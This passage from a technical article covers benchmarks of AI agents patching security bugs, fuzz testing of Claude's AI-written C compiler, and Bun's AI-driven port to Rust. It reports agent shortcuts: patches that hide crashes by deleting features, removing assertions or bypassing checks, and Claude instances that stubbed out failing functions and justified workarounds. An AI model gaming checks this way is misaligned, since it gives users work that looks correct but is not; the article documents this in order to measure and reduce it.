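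Agents can also copy a fix they haven't memorized. Le and colleagues describe one agent that searched the web for a bug and downloaded the official fix. Another looked through the project's change history, found an earlier fix for the same mistake, and followed it almost line for line. Both patches passed the developers' own test.

### Choosing and altering 213 bugs

PatchBench disables web search and changes the code so that a remembered patch no longer fits. Shen and colleagues take bugs from ARVO, the collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz bugs, and prepare them as follows:

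1. They identify the functions that the developers repaired, and record the stack trace when the crashing input first reaches one of them.
2. They compare it with the stack trace at the crash. They keep the bug only if the repaired functions are missing from the crash trace and the two traces have at most half of their functions in common.
3. They apply the repair in reverse to newer versions of the project, and use the newest version in which this brings back the same crash.
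4. They rewrite the code around the bug without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, restructuring loops or moving a condition into a new function.
5. They write a reference patch by hand, based on the developers' repair but without any unrelated changes.
6. They keep the bug only if a fuzzer works on the program and the repaired version passes at least one unit test.

For step 2, suppose one trace contains `main`, `compile` and `generate`, and the other contains `main`, `run` and `read_arguments`. The traces share one function out of five, an overlap of 0.2, so the bug would qualify.

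Step 5 also removes bugs whose recorded fix is wrong. For example, ARVO's recorded fix for an overflow in the graphics library Skia changed how the harness interpreted its input. The original input no longer caused a crash, but the overflow was still there.

The finished benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 projects. When Shen and colleagues checked three agents on it, at most 1.4% of each agent's patches scored above 0.75. This drop doesn't show how much memory had helped before, because the new tasks are also harder. About 40% of the patches scored zero, which means they changed entirely different places in the code than the reference patch did.

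The choice of bugs also affects the scores. PatchBench excludes the roughly 54% of ARVO's bugs whose repairs change a function in the crash trace, so its results apply to bugs whose cause is some distance from the crash. Agents may well do better on the excluded bugs.

### Twenty minutes of fuzzing for each bug

A coverage-guided fuzzer is designed to reach new code, so it tends to move away from the bug that a patch is meant to fix. A directed fuzzer concentrates on a chosen part of the program. Shen, Kolluri and colleagues (2020) introduced ConcFuzz, the directed fuzzer that PatchBench uses, in *Localizing Patch Points From One Exploit*. They built it to find where a patch should go, which requires many runs similar to the crashing one. (The lead authors of this paper and the PatchBench paper are different people named Shen.)

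ConcFuzz follows the path of the original crashing input branch by branch. At each branch, it generates inputs that should reach the same point and then either stay on the path or leave it. To do this, it keeps the bytes that determined the earlier branches and randomly changes others.

A simplified version of an example from the ConcFuzz paper shows what this produces. The program reads two numbers from a file, `size` and `count`:

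```c
if (count > 20)
    return -1;
if (size <= 10)
    buffer = malloc(size);
else
    buffer = malloc(2 * size);
write(count, buffer);      // write this many bytes
```

| `size` | `count` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | Overflow (the original crashing input) |
| 10 | 12 | Overflow |
| 10 | 8 | No error |
| 12 | 15 | No error, because the buffer has 24 bytes |
| 10 | 25 | The program rejects the input |

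A patch that blocks writes of 15 or more bytes would stop the original crash but fail on the second input. A patch that blocks every write would prevent all overflows but fail on the third and fourth inputs.

Shen and colleagues run ConcFuzz for ten minutes on the vulnerable program, compiled with a sanitizer. They then run an ordinary fuzzer for another ten minutes, starting from a corpus of up to ten inputs derived from the original one. Next, they run all the resulting inputs on both the vulnerable program and the version with the reference patch. Inputs that crash only the vulnerable program become the crashing set, and inputs that cause no error in either version become the benign set. A patch has to pass four checks:

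1. None of the crashing inputs triggers a sanitizer error. The program may handle such an input or reject it.
2. None of the benign inputs triggers a sanitizer error.
3. On the benign inputs, the program produces the same output as the version with the reference patch.
4. The program passes every unit test that the version with the reference patch passes.

For the third check, Shen and colleagues modify the harness to record results such as decoded values or file contents. They discard any input whose output varies from run to run. Unlike AutoPatchBench's debugger, PatchBench compares only the final output, so two patches can work differently inside and still match. The bad repair of `greet` that copies none of the name would fail if the harness recorded the greeting.

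The directed stage found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug, while the ordinary stage found four. This supports the criticism that AutoPatchBench's ten minutes of ordinary fuzzing produce few further tests of the bug. But some of the 33 inputs may be very similar, so they don't necessarily test a patch eight times as thoroughly.

Fuzzing the vulnerable program means every agent's patch faces the same inputs, but because the fuzzer never runs on the patched program, it can't look for inputs that reach a mistake in the new code. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) searches the patched program instead. Once one AI agent's patch blocks the original input, a second agent looks for a different input that triggers the same vulnerability. It succeeded in 41% of runs on 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. When it does, the first agent has to block that input too. On test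 inputs that neither agent had seen, this raised the share of attacks blocked from 78.1%, for a single attempt by Claude Code, to 84.7%.

### Failed security and changed behaviour

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents, including three systems built for the AI Cyber Challenge. This table shows the six that solved the most tasks, apart from OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.8 and the contest system Buttercup:

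| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Stopped all crashing inputs | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, from the AI Cyber Challenge | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
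| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Codex stopped the original crash in 207 of the 213 tasks. Of those patches, 33 failed on other crashing inputs, and another 48 failed the checks on benign inputs or the unit tests. So most of its bad patches survived every crashing input that 20 minutes of fuzzing had produced. More of Claude Code's patches failed on other crashing inputs (47) than on the remaining checks (40).

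Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% passed every check. Testing only the original input therefore overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. About 17 percentage points of the difference came from patches that failed on other crashing inputs, and about 21 came from patches that failed the later checks. Nearly all of those 21 points were due to changed outputs and failed unit tests, since new memory errors on benign inputs were rare.

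Testing patches on the original crashing input is also a poor way to rank agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks. One reason is that the agents have the crashing input and can keep editing until the crash stops. An experiment by Le and colleagues on 25 C and C++ bugs shows a similar effect. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%, but the share of patches that passed the developers' new tests rose only from 28% to 36%, a difference of two bugs.

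Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the share of tasks Codex solved only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

The most common fault, an incomplete check near the crash as in mruby, accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed later. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before it overflowed, but other inputs could carry the same bad values into different arrays. Only 33 of the 81 patches failed on another crashing input, so at least eight of the incomplete checks stopped every stored crash and failed only because they changed the program's behaviour.

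Other patches removed or changed too much. Buttercup fixed an overflow in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting all the code that extracts information from encrypted connections. In assimp, a library that loads 3D models, Claude Code prevented an overflow by rewriting a loop, but the new loop changed the number of faces in the model.

### Developers' tests and manual review

Changed behaviour was also the main problem in PVBench, the collection of 209 bugs that includes the PHP `range()` example. Yu and colleagues reported in March 2026 that 1,250 of 2,952 apparently successful patches (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests.

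Yu and colleagues examined those 1,250 patches and found that 680 violated the program's specification, as the `range()` patch did. Another 515 changed a function, usually close to the crash, that was not the one the developers repaired. The remaining 55 used poor programming practice. One of these, in the compiler LLVM, was meant to detect an overflow by adding two signed numbers and checking whether the sum was larger than the first. This is essentially `if (x + 1 > x)`, a check that a compiler may delete.

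Of the 1,702 patches that passed the developers' tests, 172 bypassed a check or hid the error instead of properly repairing the code, for example by removing an assertion or reserving far more memory than the program needed. Excluding these leaves about 52% of the patches that originally looked successful. The systems used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old models.

In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta instead reviewed patches by hand. The team ran ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from the AI Cyber Challenge and checked all 630 results. Each agent had up to three attempts to produce a patch that compiled, passed the existing tests and stopped the crash. Depending on the combination, about 20% to 40% of the patches that met these conditions were wrong.

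The reviewers sorted the 145 wrong patches by fault, and some had more than one:

| Fault | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke a function of the program | 55 |
| Treated the symptom instead of the cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Used the wrong function or data type | 15 |
| Used the wrong kind of security measure | 15 |
| Disputed among the reviewers | 4 |

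Team Atlanta's results are similar to PatchBench's, although people judged the patches and the bugs were different. In both studies, many wrong patches changed what the program does. Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so small differences between agents mean little.

The team also had a model choose among patches that several agents wrote for the same bug. Choosing from three patches generally worked as well as choosing from more, and the result usually matched or beat the best single agent. A correct patch may be easier to recognise next to one that only hides the crash.

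Reviewers can also see differences in quality that automatic checks miss. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) presents Kumushi, a system that tries to find the cause of a bug before patching it. Human experts preferred its patches to Codex's by a 20% margin, while automatic checks showed no such gap.

### Can a reference patch be too strict?

PatchBench requires a patched program to produce the same output as the program with the reference patch on every benign input. Many of those inputs are malformed files that a fuzzer made, and programmers can reasonably disagree about whether to reject such a file or read as much of it as possible. A good patch could fail because it handles these files differently from the reference patch.

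Shen and colleagues looked for this problem in the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, and judged all 18 patches to be incorrect. This is reassuring, but the sample is small and comes from one agent, and they were judging results from their own benchmark. If 15% of such rejections were mistaken, a sample of 18 would contain no mistaken rejections about one time in 20.

The benchmark also wrongly accepts some incomplete patches. According to the same researchers, about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check (about nine of 126) left part of the cause unfixed. If those patches were not counted, Codex would have solved about 55% of the tasks.

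Other benchmarks have rejected good patches. In the blog post *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, giovannigatti (2026) tested models on 20 vulnerabilities in Python projects, using security tests that Claude Sonnet had written after seeing the official fixes. Five of the tests rejected valid alternative fixes. Correcting them raised each model's score by three to seven percentage points but didn't change the ranking. *PatchEval-Verified*, which covers 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, uses tests revised so that a valid repair doesn't have to imitate the official patch.

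Testing software sometimes rejects a correct patch. In one case from Le and colleagues, an agent correctly repaired Fiber, a Go web framework, and also improved a test in a file where the developers had added their own tests. The software couldn't combine the two edits, so it recorded the patch as a failure. Conflicts like this affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run, until the researchers restored the test files before adding the developers' tests.

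Tests that compare behaviour can still accept a patch very different from the maintainers' own. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) compares patched programs with the maintainers' version on hidden inputs. For one bug in OpenSC, software for smart cards, three models passed with small local patches, while the maintainers had made a broader repair in two other files. Accepting such patches is a strength only if the hidden inputs tested everything the broader repair was meant to protect.

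Official patches can also be flawed. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which about 12% of security patches were defective, with about 7% not fully fixing the vulnerability and 5% introducing a new one. Iranmanesh and colleagues found 14 gaps in official fixes that the developers later closed, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. PatchBench's manual audit of its reference patches matters because a patch that matches an official one can reproduce its mistakes.

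Most people who need a patch have no reference to compare it with. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one on benign inputs. This would catch many accidental changes in behavior, but it would also flag changes that a correct repair has to make. In mruby, for example, the compiler bug affected some programs that didn't crash, so a correct patch changes their output.

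### Results for newer models

Newer models write better patches. With the same OpenHands software, GPT-5 solved 42.3% of PatchBench and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2%, a gain of almost 16 points. Their rates of stopping the original crash differed by only two points, so testing only that input would have missed most of the improvement. Team Atlanta also found progress on its 63 crashes, from 33 correct repairs by Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 to about 45 by the best combinations in early 2026.

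Vals AI has tested more recent models, with results up to 5 November 2026. A model listed as Wonder came first with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0%, Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 76.3%. These overall scores combine 56 patching tasks with 60 tasks in which the model must find an input that crashes a program, so they aren't success rates for patching. Vals AI also counts a refusal as a failure, which may explain why GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.1%.

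## Random programs fed to an AI-written C compiler

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a whole C compiler, about 100,000 lines of Rust, whereas the patches in PatchBench change small parts of programs that people wrote. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, described it that February in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of the model worked in parallel for two weeks, without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini designed the tests and the system that ran the copies, but left the debugging to the model.

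Claude's C Compiler (CCC) passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including one from GCC, and built a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. PostgreSQL compiled with CCC passes all 237 of the database's regression tests, according to Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the project's README file. But the only paragraph of that file written by a human advises against using the compiler, because "None of it has been validated for correctness".

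### Wrong code from a compiler that doesn't crash

A miscompilation occurs when a compiler accepts a valid program and silently turns it into machine code that does something else. The following lines show how this can happen:

```c
int x = -1;
long y = (long)x;          // should still be -1
printf("%ld\n", y);
```

On 64-bit Linux, an `int` has 32 bits and a `long` has 64. The `int` value −1 is stored as 32 ones. To convert it to a `long`, the compiled program must copy the leftmost bit, which gives the sign, into the 32 new positions. This step, called sign extension, produces 64 ones, which is again −1. If the program fills the new positions with zeros instead, the result is 4,294,967,295.

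CCC made this mistake in some conversions. It sometimes stored an expression's value in a wider type than the one the expression has under the rules of C, and when it compiled a conversion, it looked up the storage type. If that type was already 64 bits wide, CCC could treat the conversion from `int` to `long` as unnecessary and leave out the sign extension. The bug affected only expressions stored this way, and CCC may well have compiled an example as simple as this one correctly.

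Running AddressSanitizer on the compiler would not reveal this bug, because choosing the wrong instruction involves no invalid memory access. The compiled program may not make one either, since it only prints the wrong number. A miscompilation can still cause a memory error later, for example if the program uses `y` as an array index. All the CCC failures described here are wrong outputs, not memory errors in the compiler.

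To detect a miscompilation, a tester needs to know what the compiled program should do. When the Linux kernel didn't work, Carlini's agents couldn't tell which of its many files CCC had miscompiled, so Carlini had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and CCC compile the rest. If the kernel still failed, the fault was among the files CCC had compiled, and the agents could narrow it down by giving some of those files back to GCC. This worked, but it tested CCC only on kernel code.

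### Csmith and YARPGen

Csmith and YARPGen generate new C programs to test compilers. John Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, helped to create both.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes how Csmith builds a program piece by piece, making random choices from a grammar for part of the C language. Every program must have exactly one correct result, so Csmith avoids undefined behaviour by analysing each new piece before keeping it and putting safety checks around risky arithmetic. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the values of its global variables.

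Csmith doesn't compute the checksum a program should print, so the tester uses differential testing, which means building the program with several compilers and comparing the output. With three compilers, a majority vote usually identifies the faulty one. All three could in theory make the same mistake, but Yang and colleagues had never seen two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested miscompiled some valid programs.

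CCC runs the same optimisations at every setting, so it would be useless to test it by comparing its results with optimisation turned on and off, as testers often do with other compilers.

YARPGen instead tracks the value of every variable while it writes the program (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020, *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*). This is feasible because its standard programs contain no loops. If the next operation would be undefined, YARPGen replaces it with a safe one. For example, 2,000,000,000 + 1,500,000,000 is too large for an `int`, so YARPGen changes the plus to a minus.

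Because YARPGen tracks all the values, it can also compute what the program should print, so a tester doesn't need a second compiler. Livinskii and colleagues still compared compilers in their own tests, because a stored answer interferes with shrinking the program later. They found more than 220 bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler.

Someone tested CCC with both generators and posted the results on GitHub. CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr (2026) thought this "seemed pretty bad", though it matched what he had heard about the compiler.

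A very short fuzzing run was enough to trigger these bugs, because at a failure rate of 5%, a tester has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure in 101 programs. The test suites probably missed them because random programs mix large and small, signed and unsigned integers much more freely than people usually do. The agents had also worked towards passing those suites, so a high score is weaker evidence that CCC would handle other programs.

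### Find, shrink, repair, repeat

Regehr wanted to know how wrong the compiler was, so in March 2026 he set up a loop:

1. YARPGen generates programs until CCC miscompiles one.
2. A tool called C-Vise shrinks that program.
3. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, repairs CCC and adds the small program to its tests.
4. YARPGen starts again on the repaired compiler.

The second step, test-case reduction, matters because generated programs are large and hard to debug. Csmith found the most bugs with programs of about 81 kilobytes. C-Vise, mostly a Python version of an older tool called C-Reduce, tries many small simplifications and keeps each one that preserves the miscompilation. The result is typically a few lines long. Reducing real software is more complicated. *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation*, a post on Regehr's blog, starts from a single failing unit test that needs 128 C files to run.

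Reduction can also introduce undefined behaviour. If the tool deletes the line that initialises a variable, for example, the program may print different numbers when built with two correct compilers, which looks like a miscompilation. Sanitizers can't detect the compiler's mistake, but they can check the reduced test program for undefined behaviour. Livinskii and colleagues used AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer for this. One of Regehr's reduced programs did contain undefined behaviour. Codex "did go badly wrong" trying to fix it, and Regehr noticed and threw the work away.

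Some bugs are far more common than others, so the tester has to repair each one before looking for the next. Livinskii and colleagues give the example of three bugs that affect 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% of test programs. Until the tester fixes the first, it causes about 99% of the failures and hides the other two.

After 11 repairs, Regehr ran YARPGen overnight and found no miscompilations in the roughly 200,000 programs that CCC compiled. He then ran Csmith for another night and found none in about 200,000 more.

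According to Codex's summaries, 10 of the 11 bugs involved the size or sign of an integer. In one, CCC could get the sign wrong when it negated an unsigned constant. In several others, it replaced a 64-bit operation with a 32-bit one where this changed the result. The eleventh bug could make a branch depend on the wrong value.

The Csmith result is more informative than the YARPGen result. Regehr had used YARPGen to find the bugs, so Codex's repairs might have worked only for the kind of program that YARPGen generates. But the failures on Csmith's programs also disappeared, even though Csmith had played no part in the repairs.

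Codex was also less likely to pass the tests with the kind of bad repair that AutoPatchBench and PatchBench exposed. A patch can stop a crash by disabling a feature, but a miscompilation test passes only if the compiled program prints the right number. If Codex had made CCC handle only one program correctly, YARPGen would probably have found a similar failure soon afterwards. Regehr had half expected clumsy patches that made the compiler worse, and was impressed that Codex needed only the reduced programs and two good compilers, GCC and LLVM, for comparison. He didn't review the repairs, so he can't say whether they are good beyond appearing to work.

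### What 200,000 clean programs rule out

After 200,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/200,000, or 1.5 programs in 100,000, with 95% confidence. The rule assumes that the tests are independent, so it suits Csmith and YARPGen better than AFL, which uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones.

Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through older versions of GCC and LLVM, which gives a rough comparison:

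| Compiler | Csmith programs miscompiled |
|---|---|
| CCC before Regehr's repairs | 13.9% (14 of 101) |
| CCC after 11 repairs | At most 0.0015%, with 95% confidence |
| LLVM 2.4, the worst version tested | 7.5% |
| GCC 4.5.0, the best GCC version tested | 0.0054% |
| LLVM 2.8, the best LLVM version tested | 0.0002% |

The repaired CCC appears to beat every version of GCC in that experiment, but this doesn't make it a better compiler. Yang and colleagues compiled each program at five optimisation settings, and most of the bugs that random testing finds in mature compilers are in their optimisers. CCC does so little optimisation that the programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC compiles with optimisation turned off.

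The limit of 1.5 in 100,000 also applies only to programs that these generators write. The version of Csmith described in 2011 writes programs without strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or memory from `malloc`. YARPGen's programs are more restricted still, and their test code contains no function calls. CCC has known faults in features that neither generator tests. For example, according to its README, it treats `_Atomic` variables, which threads can share safely, as ordinary variables.

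Both generators also write only valid programs, so they can't test whether CCC rejects invalid ones. Shape of Code's *investigating an llm generated c compiler* (2026) found that it often doesn't. CCC accepts, for instance, programs that do arithmetic on a whole record or declare two variables with the same name in the same scope.

### Compilers that become immune to one generator

Experience with GCC and LLVM shows that many bugs can remain after a generator stops finding them. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson, in *CSMITHEDGE*, describe compilers as becoming "immune" to a fuzzer, which is also called saturation. The remaining bugs need programs that the fuzzer never or almost never generates. In July 2019, Regehr reported that LLVM had handled a million Csmith programs overnight without a crash or miscompilation. The rule of three would put LLVM's failure rate on such programs at no more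 than three in a million.

But other methods kept finding bugs. Even-Mendoza and colleagues suspected that Csmith's safety checks made its programs too uniform, so they built a version that leaves some of them out and then discards any test that has undefined behaviour. This version found seven new miscompilations (five in GCC, one in LLVM and one in Microsoft's compiler), while thorough testing of the same compilers with ordinary Csmith had found none.

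YARPGen found 62 bugs in LLVM and 83 in GCC, both of which Csmith had already tested heavily. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr later rebuilt YARPGen to test how compilers optimise loops, and the new version found 122 more bugs across several compilers (*Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*). In July 2026, *GapForge*, which aims its programs at parts of a compiler that existing tests don't cover, reported three miscompilations in LLVM and one in GCC.

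An old random program generator can start finding bugs again when the compiler changes. RISE, an industry project, runs Csmith and YARPGen continuously on GCC and still finds bugs that GCC's test suite misses.

Reading a compiler's source code can find bugs that fuzzing might miss. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, had AI models write fuzzers for two graphics-chip compilers. When the fuzzers began to slow down, he had Claude agents read the source code of one of the compilers, LLVM's compiler for AMD chips, and they reported a possible bug every four minutes. The agents were sometimes wrong about what counts as a bug, so their reports were less reliable than those from the fuzzer, which demonstrated each miscompilation by running a program. But the agents also found a serious error in how LLVM's compiler for x86 processors handles data shared between threads, and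 Lebar thinks a fuzzer would have had great difficulty finding it.

CCC has had much less testing than GCC or LLVM, so it may well have other bugs despite two nights of testing without a failure. Regehr says it "undoubtedly contains more" that his two generators can't trigger.

### Regehr's verdict

Regehr found CCC impressive in some ways. He thinks many programmers couldn't write such a capable compiler in six months. It also needed only 11 repairs to appear correct on the programs that Csmith and YARPGen generate. He says this was not guaranteed, because CCC might have been so specialised for its original tests that no reasonable number of repairs would have made it work on other code.

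On the other hand, he considers the 11 bugs basic, mostly mistakes someone would make by implementing C without reading the standard carefully. He doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC, and recalls perhaps one or two in the early days of Clang. This may be slightly too generous to human programmers. The first example in the Csmith paper is a version of GCC, heavily modified for Ubuntu, that treated 1 as greater than 255 when one number was signed and the other unsigned. Csmith also found six mistakes with signed comparisons in CompCert. CompCert's developers had proved much of the compiler correct, but not the part that contained these bugs.

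Regehr also points out that the training data of language models includes many C compilers, which makes writing another one less remarkable. He concludes that CCC "isn't even a useful prototype" for people who work on production compilers.

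## Fuzzing Bun after its AI-written port to Rust

Bun is a JavaScript runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month, whereas Claude's C Compiler came with a warning not to use it. Bun's developers wrote most of it in Zig, a low-level language that leaves memory management to the programmer, as C does. In May 2026, Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days.

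Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, directed the port. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and that he works there. Most of the published figures about the port come from him or his team.

### Why the Zig version kept having use-after-free bugs

Sumner lists 13 bugs fixed in a single release, Bun 1.3.14. Four are use-after-free errors, two are out-of-bounds accesses, one is a double free and one is a race between threads. The other five are memory leaks, where the program never frees memory it no longer needs.

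Many of these bugs come from mixing two ways of managing memory. JavaScript has a garbage collector, which frees an object automatically once the program can no longer reach it. Zig code frees memory by hand. Bun constantly passes data between the two, and a JavaScript function can change or release memory while Zig code still holds a pointer to it. One of the repaired bugs, in Bun's code for HTTP/2 connections, worked roughly like this:

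1. The Zig code finds a stream in a table and keeps a pointer to it.
2. It calls a JavaScript function supplied by the user.
3. That function opens another stream. The table has to grow, so its entries move to a new block of memory.
4. The Zig code resumes and uses the old pointer.

Bun's developers already ran their test suite with AddressSanitizer (ASan) on every change. ASan can catch the last step, but only if a test opens a stream inside such a function just when the table needs to grow. They also ran Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, around the clock. It is more likely than the test suite to produce this sequence, but it still has to generate the right calls in the right order.

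Sumner doesn't say how the team found each of the 13 bugs, so fuzzing may well have found some. He complains that these checks come late. ASan reports an error only when the code runs, and fuzzing starts after a change has been merged into the main version. Both help developers fix bugs one at a time, but neither prevents new ones.

### What Rust's compiler rejects

In Rust, every piece of memory has one owner, and the compiler frees the memory when the owner goes out of use. This is the earlier `note` example in Rust:

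```rust
let note = String::from("hello");
drop(note);                // give the memory back
println!("{}", note);      // compiler error
```

The C version compiles and reads freed memory. The Rust version doesn't compile, so nobody needs to find an input that triggers the bug.

The compiler also keeps track of references, which are pointers that borrow memory from its owner. The part that does this is called the borrow checker. It rejects a simple version of the HTTP/2 bug:

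```rust
let mut streams = vec![10, 20];
let first = &streams[0];   // borrow the first item
streams.push(30);          // compiler error: this could move the items
println!("{}", first);
```

Rust's automatic clean-up also helps prevent leaks and double frees, because the programmer writes the clean-up code once for each type of object. In Zig, the programmer has to write it everywhere it is needed, and can easily forget it or run it twice in rarely used error-handling code.

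The compiler often can't know an array index in advance, so a Rust program checks the index while running and stops with an error, called a panic, if it's out of range. A panic can still take down a server, but it doesn't corrupt memory. The Zig version of Bun had such checks on Windows, but the team left them out of the macOS and Linux releases.

### What `unsafe` lets back in

These guarantees don't cover C or C++ code. About a fifth of Bun is C++, and it also includes large libraries such as SQLite and JavaScriptCore, Safari's JavaScript engine. Rust's compiler can't check how long a C library will keep a pointer.

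Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe`. Inside it, they can call C functions and follow raw pointers, which the borrow checker doesn't track, but they must make sure themselves that the memory is still valid. A mistake there can cause any of the errors that safe Rust prevents, and the crash may happen far away, outside any `unsafe` block.

Sumner chose a close translation over a redesign, so that the team would still recognise its own program. The port therefore kept many Zig-style uses of pointers, which Rust allows only inside `unsafe` blocks. He planned to remove these gradually after the release.

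### A million assertions and two reviewers

Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. The tests use Bun from the outside, so the same tests work whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. On Debian Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make 1,386,826 checks. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after the whole suite passed on six platforms, and says nobody skipped or deleted a test.

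Before translating anything, Claude wrote a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust and a table recording how long each field of each data structure had to stay valid. After a trial on three files, up to 64 instances of Claude translated all 1,448 files. One instance wrote each piece of code, two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections.

The first complete draft didn't compile, and at one point it had about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner prompted the instances to make the code compile, some replaced the failing functions with empty stand-ins. This is the same kind of shortcut as the patches in AutoPatchBench that stopped a crash by deleting code. Some instances also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the problem stopped within a few hours.

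Each reviewer saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner describes one memory-safety bug that this review caught. Bun was closing a pipe, a channel between two programs, through the C library libuv. Libuv keeps the pipe's address while it finishes closing the pipe, then calls a function that frees the memory. But Rust had already freed that memory automatically at the end of the block, so libuv would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled without errors. The fix was to stop Rust from freeing the pipe.

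Sumner says the reviewers caught many bugs, but gives no total and no estimate of how many they missed. The same model wrote and reviewed the code, so the reviewers may share the writers' blind spots. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, comparing it side by side with the original, but nobody could carefully read a million new lines in 11 days.

Passing the test suite is good evidence that the Rust version behaves like the Zig version. It's much weaker evidence of memory safety, because the Zig version also passed these tests while it contained the use-after-free bugs that Sumner wanted to remove.

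### The Miri issue

Two days after the merge, programmers were discussing an issue on Bun's GitHub repository titled "codebase fails basic miri checks, allows for UB in safe rust" (UB is undefined behaviour). Miri runs a Rust program in an interpreter and checks every step. According to its documentation, it detects out-of-bounds accesses, uses of freed or uninitialised memory, data races and several errors specific to Rust.

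The issue concerned `PathString`, a type that Bun uses to store file paths. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the example, which in simplified form is:

```rust
let text = Box::new(*b"hello");         // allocate five bytes
let path = PathString::init(&*text);    // remember where they are
drop(text);                             // give them back
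println!("{:?}", path.slice());         // read them anyway
```

This is the `note` bug again, but now it compiles. `PathString` stores the address as a plain number, and `slice` turns it back into a reference inside an `unsafe` block, so the compiler can no longer track that the reference depends on `text`. None of the four lines is marked `unsafe`, so a programmer would reasonably expect the compiler to catch the mistake.

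Rust programmers call a function unsound if safe code can use it to cause undefined behaviour. `PathString::init` was clearly unsound. The example doesn't show that Bun itself ever used the function this way. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), developers who discussed the issue noted that only particular patterns of use trigger it.

The proposed fix, pull request 30728, marks the function as `unsafe`. Callers would have to write `unsafe` themselves and take responsibility for keeping the text in memory while `PathString` refers to it, but `PathString` would be no safer to use.

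The team responded more broadly by starting to use Miri. On 17 May, Sumner added a command that runs it on selected parts of Bun written purely in Rust, according to *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), a digest of changes to the project. The same change fixed an aliasing error in `HiveArray`, one of Bun's data structures. Rust doesn't allow two active references to the same data if either can change it, and the compiler relies on this rule when it optimises a program.

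By July, Miri was checking a growing share of the code automatically. It can't check all of Bun, because it can't run most C and C++ code or use many features of the operating system. It also checks only what happens in a particular run, so it needs good inputs just as ASan does.

### 13,365 unsafe blocks

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks on 21 May. The audit, which Bun labels as AI-generated, estimates that developers could turn about 9,300 of them into safe code. The other 4,000 or so would have to stay, mostly because they connect Rust to C and C++.

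The total is reliable because anyone can repeat the count with a text search. The estimate of how much could be removed depends on the judgement of AI classifiers. For the most common patterns only, two classifiers read the code independently and a third settled their disagreements. One of these patterns turns a read-only reference into one that can change the data, which safe Rust forbids.

In his July post, Sumner put the total at about 13,000, so it had hardly changed in seven weeks. These blocks contained about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, and 78% of the blocks were one line long.

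The number of `unsafe` blocks is a poor measure of danger. A single bad block in `PathString` can cause errors wherever other code uses that type, while thousands of simple calls to C functions may be fine. The audit also found functions in Bun that are presented as safe but can cause undefined behaviour. Correcting these is the first step in the audit's plan, although it wouldn't reduce the number of `unsafe` blocks.

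### 100 billion runs of the parsers

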